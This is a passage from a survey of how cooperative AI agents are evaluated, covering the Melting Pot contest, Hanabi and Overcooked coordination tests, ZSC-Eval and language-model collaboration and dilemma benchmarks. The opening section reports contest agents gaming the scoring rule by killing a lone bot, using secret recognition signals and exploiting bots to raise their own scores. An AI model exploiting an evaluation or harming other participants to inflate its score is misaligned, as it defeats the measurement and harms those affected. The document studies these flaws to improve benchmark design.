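The contest's scoring rule did not penalise focal agents for harming a bot, and doing so could raise their score. Suppose eight focal agents and one bot each hold a ninth of the walls in Territory. If the focal agents remove the bot and divide its walls without destroying any, their average share rises from 1/9 to 1/8. Their score goes up by 12.5%, and the bot gets nothing for the rest of the episode.

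In the match videos, Trivedi and colleagues saw two focal agents kill the only bot and then share the territory. In a Clean Up scenario where the bots clean if a focal agent starts cleaning, focal agents used the line-up to recognise one another, got the bots to clean and then left to eat apples.

The organisers examined the twelve highest-ranked entries and found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low ones. The problem was worst among the hand-written policies. The top two teams did very well on a few substrates and very badly on others, which the overall ranking hid. When the organisers estimated the separate abilities of eight submissions, the contest winner had the lowest estimate for the prisoner's dilemma. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later found that top entries were more likely to score well where the scenario didn't call for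 cooperation.

Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons:

- Hand-written policies fitted themselves to the focal score more than learned ones did. The organisers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and they hadn't allowed for people who would write the exploit themselves.
- Ranking teams on each substrate separately would have stopped a team from winning on the strength of a few. The final scenarios may also have been too similar to the public ones, and more varied scenarios would have helped.
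- Several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial play better than one.

The organisers could have acted on the last of these before the contest. Leibo and colleagues had proposed measuring the bots' per-capita return, as an indication of how trained agents might affect people, and how evenly the bots' returns were spread. *Melting Pot 2.0* repeated both proposals. Leibo and colleagues had also tried the measures out and found that, on average, the bots earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones. However, they left out resident-mode scenarios, which have few bots to average over. The measure matters most in those scenarios, because a lone bot is especially vulnerable among focal agents who recognise one another.

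*Melting Pot 2.0* prefers the focal return as the main score partly because total payoff isn't useful in games of pure conflict, but none of the four contest substrates is such a game. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, which they define as the sum of all players' returns. They selected scenarios in which an agent could do both, but the ranking rewarded agents only for achieving their own goals, so a team could do well by ignoring social welfare.

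A low return for the bots is a useful warning sign but an imperfect measure of harm. In Territory, a bot that does nothing earns nothing even if the focal agents leave it alone. In Commons Harvest, apples stop growing back once players strip a patch, and *Melting Pot 2.0* recommends zapping greedy bots that come too close. Zapping them lowers their return, at least for a while, but protects the apples. A low return is therefore strong evidence of harm if the bots were peaceful, but much weaker evidence if they were stripping patches.

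### Strengths and faults of fixed bots

Fixed bots make results repeatable. A team in 2023 could compare its agents with baselines from 2022, provided the scenarios had stayed the same. A round robin does not allow this comparison once the entrants have changed. Between the first release and *Melting Pot 2.0*, one of three learning algorithms rose from last place to first. *Melting Pot 2.0* attributes the rise mainly to an improvement in that algorithm, but the set of scenarios and the computing set-up had also changed, so the cause is uncertain.

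Failures are also easier to interpret when the evaluator knows what each bot does. One Territory scenario puts one idle bot among eight focal agents, and another puts one focal agent among eight idle bots. An agent that does well in the first but fails to claim the empty map in the second has probably not learned to take advantage of idle neighbours. This would be much harder to conclude from a tournament of unfamiliar programs.

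However, the bots cover a narrow range of behaviour. In the contest's six public prisoner's dilemma scenarios, some bots always cooperate and some always defect. The rest cooperate until someone has defected against them a set number of times (one to three), then defect for good. None plays tit for tat or otherwise returns to cooperating after it has defected, so these scenarios can't show whether an agent can repair cooperation after a mistake.

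Recognition is harder to fix than range. A recognition signal is useless to a focal agent that is alone among bots, as in the Territory scenario where one agent visits eight aggressors. But resident mode needs several focal agents, and when one submission fills all those seats, its author can build in a signal that lets them recognise each other. The organisers could give some of the seats to other teams' agents, but the score would then depend on who else had entered, which fixed bots were supposed to prevent.

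The bots also reflect the designers' view of how a good agent should respond, which is sometimes to let others do the work. In one Clean Up scenario, three focal agents visit four bots that spend much of their time cleaning and rarely eat. The visitors score best if they only eat and leave the cleaning to the bots. *Melting Pot 2.0* defends this by arguing that the group also does best that way, since the apples would otherwise go to waste. That defence fails in Coins, where a focal agent whose partner always cooperates scores best by taking every coin, even though each coin it takes of the partner's colour lowers the pair's total by 1 point.

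A high average over such scenarios shows that an agent adapts well to the players it meets, but not necessarily that it cooperates, because an agent gets full credit for exploiting a bot that allows it. Fixed bots are better suited to diagnosing failures and tracking progress than to deciding a prize, because contestants have a strong incentive to study the bots and write rules to beat them.

### How newer suites pick opponents

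Several later projects kept Melting Pot's games but changed the opponents. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rewrote nine social dilemmas, mostly from *Melting Pot 2.0*, to run on graphics processors. Training for a billion steps in Coins takes under three hours, compared with about 150 hours for the original version with a common training library. The main results are the returns agents earned during training, when each agent's opponents were the agents learning alongside it.

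They also mixed agents to check that the games are social dilemmas. The "cooperators" were trained with one reward shared by all agents, and the "defectors" were trained with each agent keeping its own reward. In the open version of Commons Harvest, a single defector severely cut the other players' returns. In Clean Up, apples grew only if at least three players were cooperators. This method needs no hand-written description of a bot, but the labels refer to how an agent was trained, not how it behaves.

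In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) adapted Clean Up and Commons Harvest for language models. They hid some of the rules, which the models have to discover over five trials on the same map. Models under test fill all five seats. Eight models each played in a team of five copies of themselves, and five of the eight, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, also played together in a mixed group. The baseline is a scripted player that eats apples as fast as it can.

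In the harvesting game, every team of copies eventually used up the apples. In the mixed group, one cooperative agent kept the apples growing in the cleaning game, although this lowered its own return, but it couldn't stop the apples from running out in the harvesting game. Five models can fill five interchangeable seats in 126 ways, and these tests cover six of them, each with three sampled sets of hidden rules. The results therefore provide little evidence of how a model would behave in other groups, such as one made up of two copies of it and three of a rival. The mixed group also changes whenever someone replaces one of its models with a newer one, a problem that doesn't arise with scripted bots.

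Some evaluations still use opponents built by the organisers. Smith and colleagues kept resident and visitor mode for their language-model agents. For games in which all players share one reward, *JaxAHT* (2026) provides hand-designed partners, partners trained by several algorithms, and partners modelled on records of human play. It divides an agent's return with each partner by an estimate of the best return any agent could achieve with that partner, so that an agent doesn't score lower just because its partner is weak.

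## Choosing partners for tests of coordination

When all players share one payoff, nobody can gain by exploiting a partner, so a low score means the team lacked skill or failed to coordinate. Researchers mostly test coordination in two games, Hanabi and Overcooked. In Hanabi, a card game, players see everyone's cards except their own. They spend a limited supply of tokens to give hints about the colour or rank of each other's cards, and they try to build five stacks, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5. The best score is 25, and three mistakes end the game. In Overcooked, cooks share a cramped kitchen and earn points for the dishes they serve.

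### Why self-play scores mislead

A hint in Hanabi can carry more than its literal meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a player who hints "blue" to get a partner to play the leftmost card. Agents that train with copies of themselves easily settle on private conventions like this, because the copies learn them too. A partner that didn't train with them will take the hint literally or read something else into it.

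Suppose "blue" could mean either "play your leftmost card" or "play your rightmost card". The team scores 1 point if both players use the same convention, whichever it is.

| | Partner understands "leftmost" | Partner understands "rightmost" |
|---|---|---|
| Hinter means "leftmost" | 1 | 0 |
| Hinter means "rightmost" | 0 | 1 |

As in the lever game, agents from separate training runs can match only by chance, so they average 0.5 together. More training won't help, because each agent already scores a perfect 1 with its own copy.

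Self-play can also rank agents in the wrong order. Hu and colleagues changed their lever game so that nine of the ten levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent that trains with itself picks one of the nine and scores 1 with its copy, but only about 0.11 on average with an agent from another run of the same training method. An agent trained to always pick the 0.9 lever scores 0.9 both with its copy and with an agent from another run of its own training method.

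The same thing happens in Hanabi on a larger scale. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with SAD, which was then the strongest learning method for the game, varying the network design and the random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in training). The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

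Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, randomly relabels the colours for each player during training, so a convention tied to one colour stops working. It raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Adding an extra training task, predicting which cards are playable, raised the score to 22.07. Self-play scores stayed between 23.9 and 24.1. One bad run can lower the cross-play average substantially, and excluding the worst of the twelve agents raises the 15.32 to 18.28.

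### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Hu and colleagues call their test setting zero-shot coordination. Several designers agree on a training method but not on a strategy. Each trains an agent separately, and the agents are first paired in the test, with no time to adapt. Ad hoc teamwork is an older and broader setting in which teammates can come from anywhere, as when a robot joins an existing football team, and agents usually try to learn about their teammates as they play. Some researchers, however, use "zero-shot coordination" for play with any unfamiliar partner.

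In the strict zero-shot setting, suitable partners are agents that other people have built with the same method. Few researchers can get several teams to write the same program, so they instead use agents trained from their own program with different random seeds. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this substitute is good enough. They made 22 versions of Other-Play for the cooperative game Yokai, varying details of the code, and trained eight seeds of each. They discarded eleven versions that played poorly even with themselves. Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions.

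That is reassuring for one method in one game, but a single team wrote all the versions. Separate teams might interpret a method's description more freely.

For ad hoc teamwork, other seeds are a poor substitute. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports these average scores in three-player Hanabi:

| Training method | With its own copies | With other training runs | With a bot cloned from human play |
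|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-Belief Learning, first level | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

The agents in the second row use no conventions, so they play equally well with their own copies and with agents from other runs. They still score seven points lower with the human-like bot. A small gap between self-play and cross-play is therefore good evidence that agents trained by the same method can work with each other, but not that they can work with other partners.

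### How ZSC-Eval builds a set of partners

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, generate varied partners without human data or hand-written strategies. The designer first lists events that can occur in the game, such as putting an ingredient in a pot. The program then draws a random weight for some of these events and gives a candidate partner the reward

r_w = r + w · φ

where r is the ordinary game reward, φ records which events have just occurred and w holds the weights. A candidate with a positive weight on an event tries to bring it about, and one with a negative weight avoids it. Keeping r in the formula discourages sabotage, and limits on the weights rule out very strange behaviour.

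Each candidate trains alongside a second agent that receives only the ordinary reward. The second agent learns to score as high as it can with that candidate, so it serves as an approximate best response.

The program then chooses a small subset of the candidates. For each best response, it counts how often each event occurs in a game and writes the counts as a list θ. It puts the products θᵢ · θⱼ into a matrix and takes the determinant as the measure of variety. Suppose there are only two events, fetching an onion and serving a dish. Two best responses that each fetch four onions and serve nothing both have counts (4, 0), so the determinant is 16 × 16 − 16 × 16 = 0. If one has (4, 0) and the other (0, 4), the determinant is 16 × 16 − 0 × 0 = 256. There are usually too many subsets to try them all, so the program samples them in a way that favours large determinants and keeps the best it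 finds. It also adds earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

The determinant compares best responses because partners who behave very differently can still require the same response. One cook might stand in a corner while another wanders about with an empty plate, but the focal agent should cook alone in both cases, so a test with both partners counts the same skill twice. Wang and colleagues confirmed that choosing partners by the partners' behaviour gives less varied best responses than their own procedure does. Their procedure selects for this variety, so that result was almost guaranteed. A comparison with human partners is a better test of the idea.

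Finally, the program divides the focal agent's score with each partner by the best response's score with that partner, much as JaxAHT does. Suppose the best response earns 40 points with a clumsy partner and 200 with a skilled one. If one agent earns 30 and 100 with these partners and another earns 10 and 120, both average 65. After the division, the first agent has 0.75 and 0.5, and the second has 0.25 and 0.6, so the first comes closer to the best response on average.

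To combine the results, Wang and colleagues drop the highest and lowest quarters and average the rest. This protects the score from outliers, but an agent could fail completely with one partner in five and the summary would not reflect how badly it failed. The range they recommend reporting next to the average also covers only the middle half of the results.

### How the choice of partners re-ranked known methods

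Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens, using people and three kinds of artificial partner. One method was plain self-play. The other four, known as HSP, FCP, MEP and COLE, train an agent with a population of varied partners. The ranks in the kitchen called Counter Circuit were:

| Partners in the test | HSP | FCP | MEP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with human ranking |
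|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – |
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Bots that imitate people | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained by self-play | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

COLE would have won if the test had used only self-play agents as partners, but it came fourth with people. In Coordination Ring, the other kitchen, ZSC-Eval's partners and the imitation bots each had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.70 for the self-play agents. With only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. The evidence for ZSC-Eval is therefore encouraging but limited, and its partners did better than the imitation bots in only one kitchen. Plain self-play came last in both kitchens with every set of partners.

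Wang and colleagues also split the benchmark's partners into a more skilled half and a less skilled half. All the methods fell further short of the best response with the more skilled half, and training with a larger population also helped less with these partners. The researchers suspect that the training populations contain too few different experts.

In a small football exercise, self-play scored 0.20 and the six other methods scored between 0.66 and 0.81. The test shows that self-play did worse than the others, but it doesn't show which method is best because the confidence intervals of the top five overlap.

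The main limitation is the list of events. A partner whose peculiarity isn't on the list will probably never appear in the test, and writing a good list requires knowing the game thoroughly.

### Other agents, imitations of people, and people

Agents from other training methods are easy to obtain as partners, but Wang and colleagues warn that they can make comparisons unfair. If one method's training population resembles the test partners, its agents have in effect already trained with them. Scripted partners avoid this problem and can be varied, but they take a lot of work to write and can rarely be reused in a new game.

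Reporting scores separately for each kind of partner makes such problems easier to spot. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) gives each agent's score with itself, with agents trained from other random seeds, with a bot that favours colour hints, with one that favours rank hints and with a bot cloned from human play. The rank-hinting bot, which learned by Other-Play, might hint "3" when its partner draws a red 3 and the red stack has reached 2, expecting the partner to play the card at once. The hint is sensible, but a partner used to colour hints may not understand it.

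In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built more capable imitations of human Hanabi players. They first trained networks to predict players' moves in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online site. The resulting bots were brittle, scoring zero in about 71% of three-player games among themselves. The researchers then trained the bots further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the imitated style, and the share of zero scores fell below 1%.

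The finished two-player bots still chose the same move as the human player 63% of the time, somewhat less often than the pure imitators, and gave hints about as often as people do. Dizdarević and colleagues hadn't yet tested them in games with people. All the data came from players who follow one published family of conventions, so a good score with these bots may not carry over to games with casual players.

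To use the bots, researchers must register an experiment in advance, and they get a single run of 1,000 games over the internet. They can't download the bots, and only 3,079 of the human games are available for training. These limits make it much harder to tailor an agent to the test partners, which is what the winners of the Melting Pot contest did.

In two-player games with these bots, an Off-Belief Learning agent that had seen no human data averaged 21.04 points. Other-Play averaged 13.91 and plain self-play 10.16, while the bots averaged 22.76 with one another. Other-Play's median was 19, far above its mean, because its agents tended to play either quite well or very badly, and a team that makes three mistakes scores zero under these rules.

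People are the most convincing test partners for agents meant to work with people, but they are expensive and no one can repeat the test exactly. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Both agents played the same 20 decks, but no one played the same deck twice. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 and the self-play agent 9.15. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 decks and worse on three.

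Hu and colleagues chose the self-play agent in that test because it worked well with agents trained from other seeds, averaging 20.99 points. Its score with people was still less than half that. These figures aren't directly comparable with those on Dizdarević and colleagues' leaderboard, because the club members kept their points after a third mistake.

### Pairs of language models

Language models can discuss their conventions before relying on them, and they usually haven't trained for the game. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on a maze that two agents had to solve together. Each agent saw a six-by-six map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents talked in free text and had to agree on every move. Another language model then extracted their route from the conversation. The agents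 scored 1 if they reached the goal, and otherwise received a partial score based on how much closer they got.

Davidson and colleagues ran 100 mazes for each model with its own copy and at least 50 for each mixed pair. Nearly all the models did worse with a copy than alone. The results for four widely used models of the time, with same-model pairs on the diagonal, were:

| Starts the conversation | With grok-3-mini | With gemini-2.5-flash | With claude-sonnet-4 | With gpt-4.1 |
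|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

When each model is paired with a copy of itself, claude-sonnet-4 scores lowest of the four, with 0.48 compared with 0.55 for gpt-4.1. But with grok-3-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, the two partners they have in common, claude-sonnet-4 averages 0.80 and gpt-4.1 averages 0.70. Copies of claude-sonnet-4 sometimes got stuck exchanging requests to confirm the previous move. Part of their low score also comes from the grading program, which couldn't handle the copies sometimes splitting up to explore separately.

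Testing a language model with copies of itself can underrate its ability to coordinate if some of its habits cause problems only when both partners have them. The opposite problem arose in Hanabi, where agents did far better with copies of themselves than with strangers.

Mixed pairs can also do worse than either model does with its own copy. Grok-3 scored 0.41 with itself and gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.39, but the two together scored only 0.16 when gpt-4.1-mini opened the conversation. When grok-3 opened, they scored 0.42. The stronger model o3 also did better with gpt-4.1-mini when o3 opened (0.77) than when it replied (0.62). It tended to set out a clear coordinate system when it opened, but partly copied its partner's vaguer style when it replied. An evaluator who tests each pair in only one order could therefore mistake an effect of who speaks first for a difference between models.

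In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the design to 32 puzzles, including mazes, scheduling problems and questions about family trees. They paired each of eleven models with a copy of itself and ran each combination 50 times. As a check, they also gave both halves of the information to a single agent, which kept 93% to 99% of its full-puzzle score, depending on the puzzle type. One model could therefore combine the halves easily, and most of the loss came from having to combine them through conversation.

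For mixed pairs, Sun and colleagues combined the weak model gpt-4.1-nano with each of three stronger models, in both speaking orders. The single-model scores were 0.35 for gpt-4.1-nano and between 0.80 and 0.93 for the stronger models. All six mixed combinations scored between 0.71 and 0.76, well above the midpoint of the two models' single-model scores but below the stronger model's. Sun and colleagues call the single-model scores same-model averages in the main text but solo scores in the appendix, so the exact differences are uncertain. A separate comparison using losses in same-model pairs shows the same pattern. Speaking order mattered less than in the mazes. The largest difference was 0.05, with the higher score when the weak model started.

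These results don't contradict the finding that some pairs did worse than both of their members. In the clearest case, grok-3 with gpt-4.1-mini, both models were poor at collaborating, and Sun and colleagues didn't test any mixed pairs of two poor collaborators.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar et al., 2026) found that when different models played Hanabi together, the team scored between what its weaker and stronger members scored when playing with copies of themselves. One likely reason is that the game has a fixed set of moves and hints, so the models don't need to agree on how to describe the board. The main comparison tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies of the same model, with ten games at each team size. The best models averaged roughly 15 to 18 points.

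One of the 17, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 14.2 points in two-player games with a copy of itself, but 5.43 with Dizdarević and colleagues' human-like bots. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points after a third mistake. But when Dizdarević and colleagues added a description of the bots' conventions to the prompt, the model's average across 100 games rose to 9.91 under the same rules. Its low score was due in large part to not knowing how its partner played. The same description made almost no difference in three-player games, where the average went from 14.38 to 14.62.

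## Choosing the scenarios

The scenario has to give an agent a reason to cooperate, even when the opponents are well chosen. An evaluator also has to work out which behavior each combination of rules and opponents rewards, preferably before running any agents.

### When cooperating pays

Smith and colleagues built their 2024 contest for language-model agents around what they call cooperation-eliciting scenarios, in which a focal agent does well if and only if it finds and uses opportunities for mutual gain.

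The same rules can make cooperation worthwhile against one opponent but not another. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, constant cooperation scores higher than constant defection against tit for tat, but lower against an opponent that always cooperates.

Smith and colleagues first divided the possible strategies in each situation into cooperative and uncooperative ones. They then wrote co-players based on common human behaviour, such as naive altruists, stubborn people and people who cooperate only if others do. They combined these co-players so that defecting might raise an agent's score in the short term but would typically lower it in the end. They also included some uncooperative groups in the final test to see whether agents could adapt when cooperating brought no benefit.

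### Checking a scenario in advance

In a matrix game, a table gives the payoffs for every combination of moves, so a designer can often calculate the best response to a scripted opponent. Against tit for tat over ten rounds, the best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 32 points.

A simulated world such as Clean Up allows far too many strategies for that calculation. Designers use a Schelling diagram instead, which has one line for what an agent earns by cooperating and another for what it earns by defecting. Both lines run over the number of co-players who cooperate. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

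- Agents earn more if all cooperate than if all defect.
- A cooperator earns more when everyone cooperates than when defectors exploit it.
- Defecting pays more than cooperating when few co-players cooperate ("fear"), when many do ("greed"), or in both cases.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both fear and greed give players a reason to defect. In the stag hunt, only fear does, because a player whose partner cooperates does best by cooperating too.

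To draw the lines, designers need agents that reliably cooperate or defect. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) produced such agents by changing the games. In Harvest, the researchers stopped some agents from picking apples where few were left, and in Cleanup they removed some agents' ability to clean. Guo and colleagues used agents trained on shared or individual rewards and averaged their returns over 30 episodes. They found fear in six of the nine SocialJax games, including Coins and all three versions of Commons Harvest, and mainly greed in the other three, including Clean Up.

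This affects the choice of bots because a group of cooperators gives the focal agent a reason to defect in Clean Up, while in Coins the focal agent does better by cooperating with a cooperator. But the diagrams describe only the agents that the designers trained, so a contestant may still find a profitable way to defect that neither line represents.

### Scenarios that test something else

If a scenario rewards defecting, a high score can't be evidence of cooperation. OpenSocialJax, by Guo and colleagues, presents a harder case, in which defecting becomes rewarding because of what the other models do. In its harvesting game, Claude Opus 5.5 left apples to regrow for much longer when playing with copies of itself than with four other models. The model's notes from the mixed group include the line "Apples held back mostly go to others". Eating quickly was a sensible response to that group,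 so it is weak evidence about whether the model can cooperate.

Sometimes defecting is best for the group as well. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game called Deadlock, which swaps two of the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, two defectors might get 3 points each and two cooperators 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. Two sensible players would both defect, so a cooperation rate of zero would be the right result.

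In other scenarios, the focal agent's behavior makes no difference to its score. SocialJax's Clean Up needs at least three cooperators, so if fewer than two of the other agents cooperate, the focal agent earns nothing whether or not it cleans. Scores from such a scenario will be close together, but close scores can also mean that the agents are equally good or that the task is too hard for all of them. For an experiment in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), researchers chose games partly by how much earlier agents' scores had varied. They compared 37 Melting Pot games and used the three with the least variation and the one with the most. It would have helped to know why the scores in the first three were so similar.

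A test can also make cooperation too easy. If every opponent plays tit for tat, an agent that always cooperates scores the same as one that retaliates, so an agent that anyone could exploit gets full marks. Adding an opponent that always defects separates the two.

### How GT-HarmBench builds scenarios from game types

Cobben and colleagues wanted realistic, high-stakes situations whose underlying game was known. They started with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. They used the language model GPT-5.1 to pick out 604 that involved strategic interaction and match each with every suitable game from a list of six, about three games per risk.

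GPT-5.1 then wrote a scenario for each of the 1,816 matches. Each has a story told from both players' points of view, two options per player and a payoff for every outcome. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. GPT-5.1 graded every scenario from 0 to 10 for realism and for how well it fitted the intended game. Cobben and colleagues kept the 1,535 that scored at least 8 on both.

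They tested 15 models, with each model choosing for both sides. The last column shows how often the choices gave the highest total payoff, averaged over models:

| Game | The difficulty | Scenarios | Best joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each player gains by defecting | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, and it is disastrous if neither does | 379 | 77% |
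| Stag hunt | Cooperating pays only if the other player cooperates | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | Both must pick the same option | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match but prefer different options | 141 | 47% |
| No conflict | None, since one option is best for both | 28 | 100% |

The no-conflict scenarios are a sanity check. Thirteen of the 15 models got all of them right, and the other two scored 96%, so the models could generally follow the stories.

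The overall average of 61% depends on how many scenarios of each type passed the filter. If each game counted equally, it would be 68%. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 both scored 63% overall, but Gemini 3 Flash reached the best joint result in 18% of prisoner's dilemmas and 85% of stag hunts, while GPT-5.2 did so in 59% and 31%. With equal weights, the two models would score 73% and 67%, respectively.

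A mechanical check found that the payoffs in 99.7% of the scenarios had the right order for their game. But the models in the main test saw the stories without the payoffs, so this is limited evidence that they faced the intended game. Two people who classified 30 of the stories without seeing the payoffs agreed with each other on 26, which suggests that the stories usually make the game clear. However, the sample is small, and the model that wrote the stories also graded them and was one of the 15 tested.

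In Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, the players choose only once, so defecting always gives a player a better result. The scenarios are therefore not cooperation-eliciting in Smith and colleagues' sense, and a model that recommends defecting may have understood the situation and put its own side first. A model could do well on these scenarios and badly in a repeated game with conditional cooperators, or the reverse. The scenarios test whether a model will give up an advantage for the common good, while the repeated game tests whether it can see that cooperating serves its own interests.

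### Matrix games, simulated worlds and role-play

The format of a scenario determines how much the designer controls and how much depends on someone's judgement, or on another language model's.

| Format | What the designer fixes | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | Moves, payoffs and number of rounds | Almost nothing |
| Story with fixed options | The options and the intended payoffs | Whether the story conveys those payoffs |
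| Simulated world | The map, rules and rewards | Which behaviour counts as cooperative |
| Language role-play | The setting, characters and background strategies | What each action leads to and how well the agent did |

Matrix games allow the clearest conclusions about strategy, but they leave out most of what makes cooperation difficult in practice, such as working out who wants what. In a simulated world, an agent has to find its way around before it can cooperate. In OpenSocialJax's cleaning game, Qwen3.5-4B was the only model whose teams came to share the work more evenly over time. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the model mastering the cleaning tools late rather than to growing cooperation.

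Role-play gives agents the most freedom. In Concordia, the simulator that Smith and colleagues used, an agent can attempt anything it can describe in words. A "game master" program decides what happens, and a language model scores the outcome. A persuasive speech might therefore succeed with one game master and fail with another. To keep the contest fair, the organisers ran every agent on the same small language model, Gemma 2. That model sometimes produced text unrelated to the task, so some low scores may reflect its limits more than the agent's strategy.

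### The number of players and the end of play

With two players, each knows who defected and can respond to that player alone. In a larger group, withholding cooperation also hurts the players who cooperated, and one agent's contribution may make little difference.

Cobben and colleagues argue that a two-player game can still represent a larger one if everyone except two players keeps doing the same thing. In Clean Up, the two-player game depends on what the others are doing. Suppose three cleaners are enough, extra cleaners add nothing, and cleaning is a nuisance. If one of the others cleans, both of the remaining two must clean to make three, much as in a stag hunt. If two others clean, one more is enough, and each of the two would rather the other did it, as in chicken. If three or more others clean, neither has any reason to. Smith and colleagues dealt with this by varying the number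 of players between scenarios.

When play will end matters as well. Suppose that after each round of a prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat there is a probability p of another round. The focal agent's expected totals are:

- always cooperating: 3 / (1 − p)
- always defecting: 5 + p / (1 − p)
- defecting and cooperating in turn: 5 / (1 − p²)

Tit for tat reacts only to the previous move, so no strategy does better against it than the best of constant cooperation, constant defection and alternating between the two. Constant cooperation does better than constant defection if p, the chance of another round, is above 1/2, and better than alternating if p is above 2/3. Matches must therefore last more than three rounds on average for constant cooperation to be the best response. If they are shorter, the scenario rewards defection even when the designer hides which round is last.

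Simulated worlds usually have a fixed time limit. An OpenSocialJax trial lasts at most 400 steps, and apples left on the trees at the end are worth nothing. An agent that knew the limit would gain by stripping the orchard just before step 400. Teams of GPT and open-source models stripped it early in every trial, so this incentive doesn't explain their results.

### Games that models already know

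Language models have probably been trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, including accounts of Axelrod's tournaments. A model that plays tit for tat may be repeating a strategy from its training data rather than working out how to treat its opponent. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) raises the same problem for groups of models that settle on a shared convention. It checks, among other things, whether a model recognises the coordination game and predicts that the players will converge.

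Evaluators usually guard against memorisation by renaming the actions and retelling the story while keeping the game the same. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) did this with familiar games such as tic-tac-toe, using 100 games per version. A model that had only memorised positions should have played noticeably worse in the new wording. The models often adapted, but a model that recognises the original game can still use what it memorised.

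Rewording a social dilemma can also change a model's judgement of what is right. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to their stories, the models reached the best joint result an average of 10.6 percentage points less often in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When they removed the stories from the 490 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time. This could be because bare payoffs resemble textbook game theory problems, or because the stories mention casualties and blame that the numbers leave out. A change in the cooperation rate after rewording therefore does not prove memorisation.

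Even the order of the options affects the results. In the coordination scenarios with payoffs shown, models matched 85% of the time, but shuffling the options lowered this by 10.5 points on average, apparently because some models had been picking whichever option came first. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares other details of presentation in the prisoner's dilemma, including how the prompt frames the instructions, describes the player's character and records earlier rounds.

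OpenSocialJax also changes the rules. In the cleaning game, agents combine two tools in order, which gives 16 possible pairs. Seven of the pairs clean or convert some kind of waste, and the assignment changes with every episode, so there are about 58 million (16!/9!) possible sets of rules, too many for any model to have memorised them all. Models can still recognise the basic dilemma of who should clean, though, and a low score may now mean that the model never found the right tools.

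### Inferring abilities from labelled scenarios

An average over many scenarios doesn't show why an agent did well. To find out, evaluators can label each scenario with the abilities it demands, then compare the agent's scores on scenarios with and without each demand. Measurement Layouts are statistical models that do this for several abilities at once.

The organisers of the 2023 Melting Pot contest labelled each of the 51 final scenarios as having or lacking each of 16 demands. Some labels were redundant. For example, "partner choice", "time pressure" and "ostracism" applied to exactly the same scenarios. Tešić and colleagues removed the duplicates and any label that wasn't associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. This left seven demands: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, coping with time pressure, acting as a visitor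 and being prosocial towards newcomers.

For each entry, the model estimates an ability θ for every demand and a single "base chance" ρ. Each of the seven labels contributes a factor to the predicted score:

λⱼ = θⱼ if the scenario has demand j, and ρ if it doesn't

predicted score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇

Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.8 and a reciprocity of 0.4. Its predicted score is 0.8⁷ = 0.21 in a scenario with no demands and 0.4 × 0.8⁶ = 0.10 in one that demands only reciprocity. Because the factors multiply, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another. Multiplying also magnifies small differences in the base chance. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.84 increases the predicted score in the scenario with no demands from 0.21 to 0.30.

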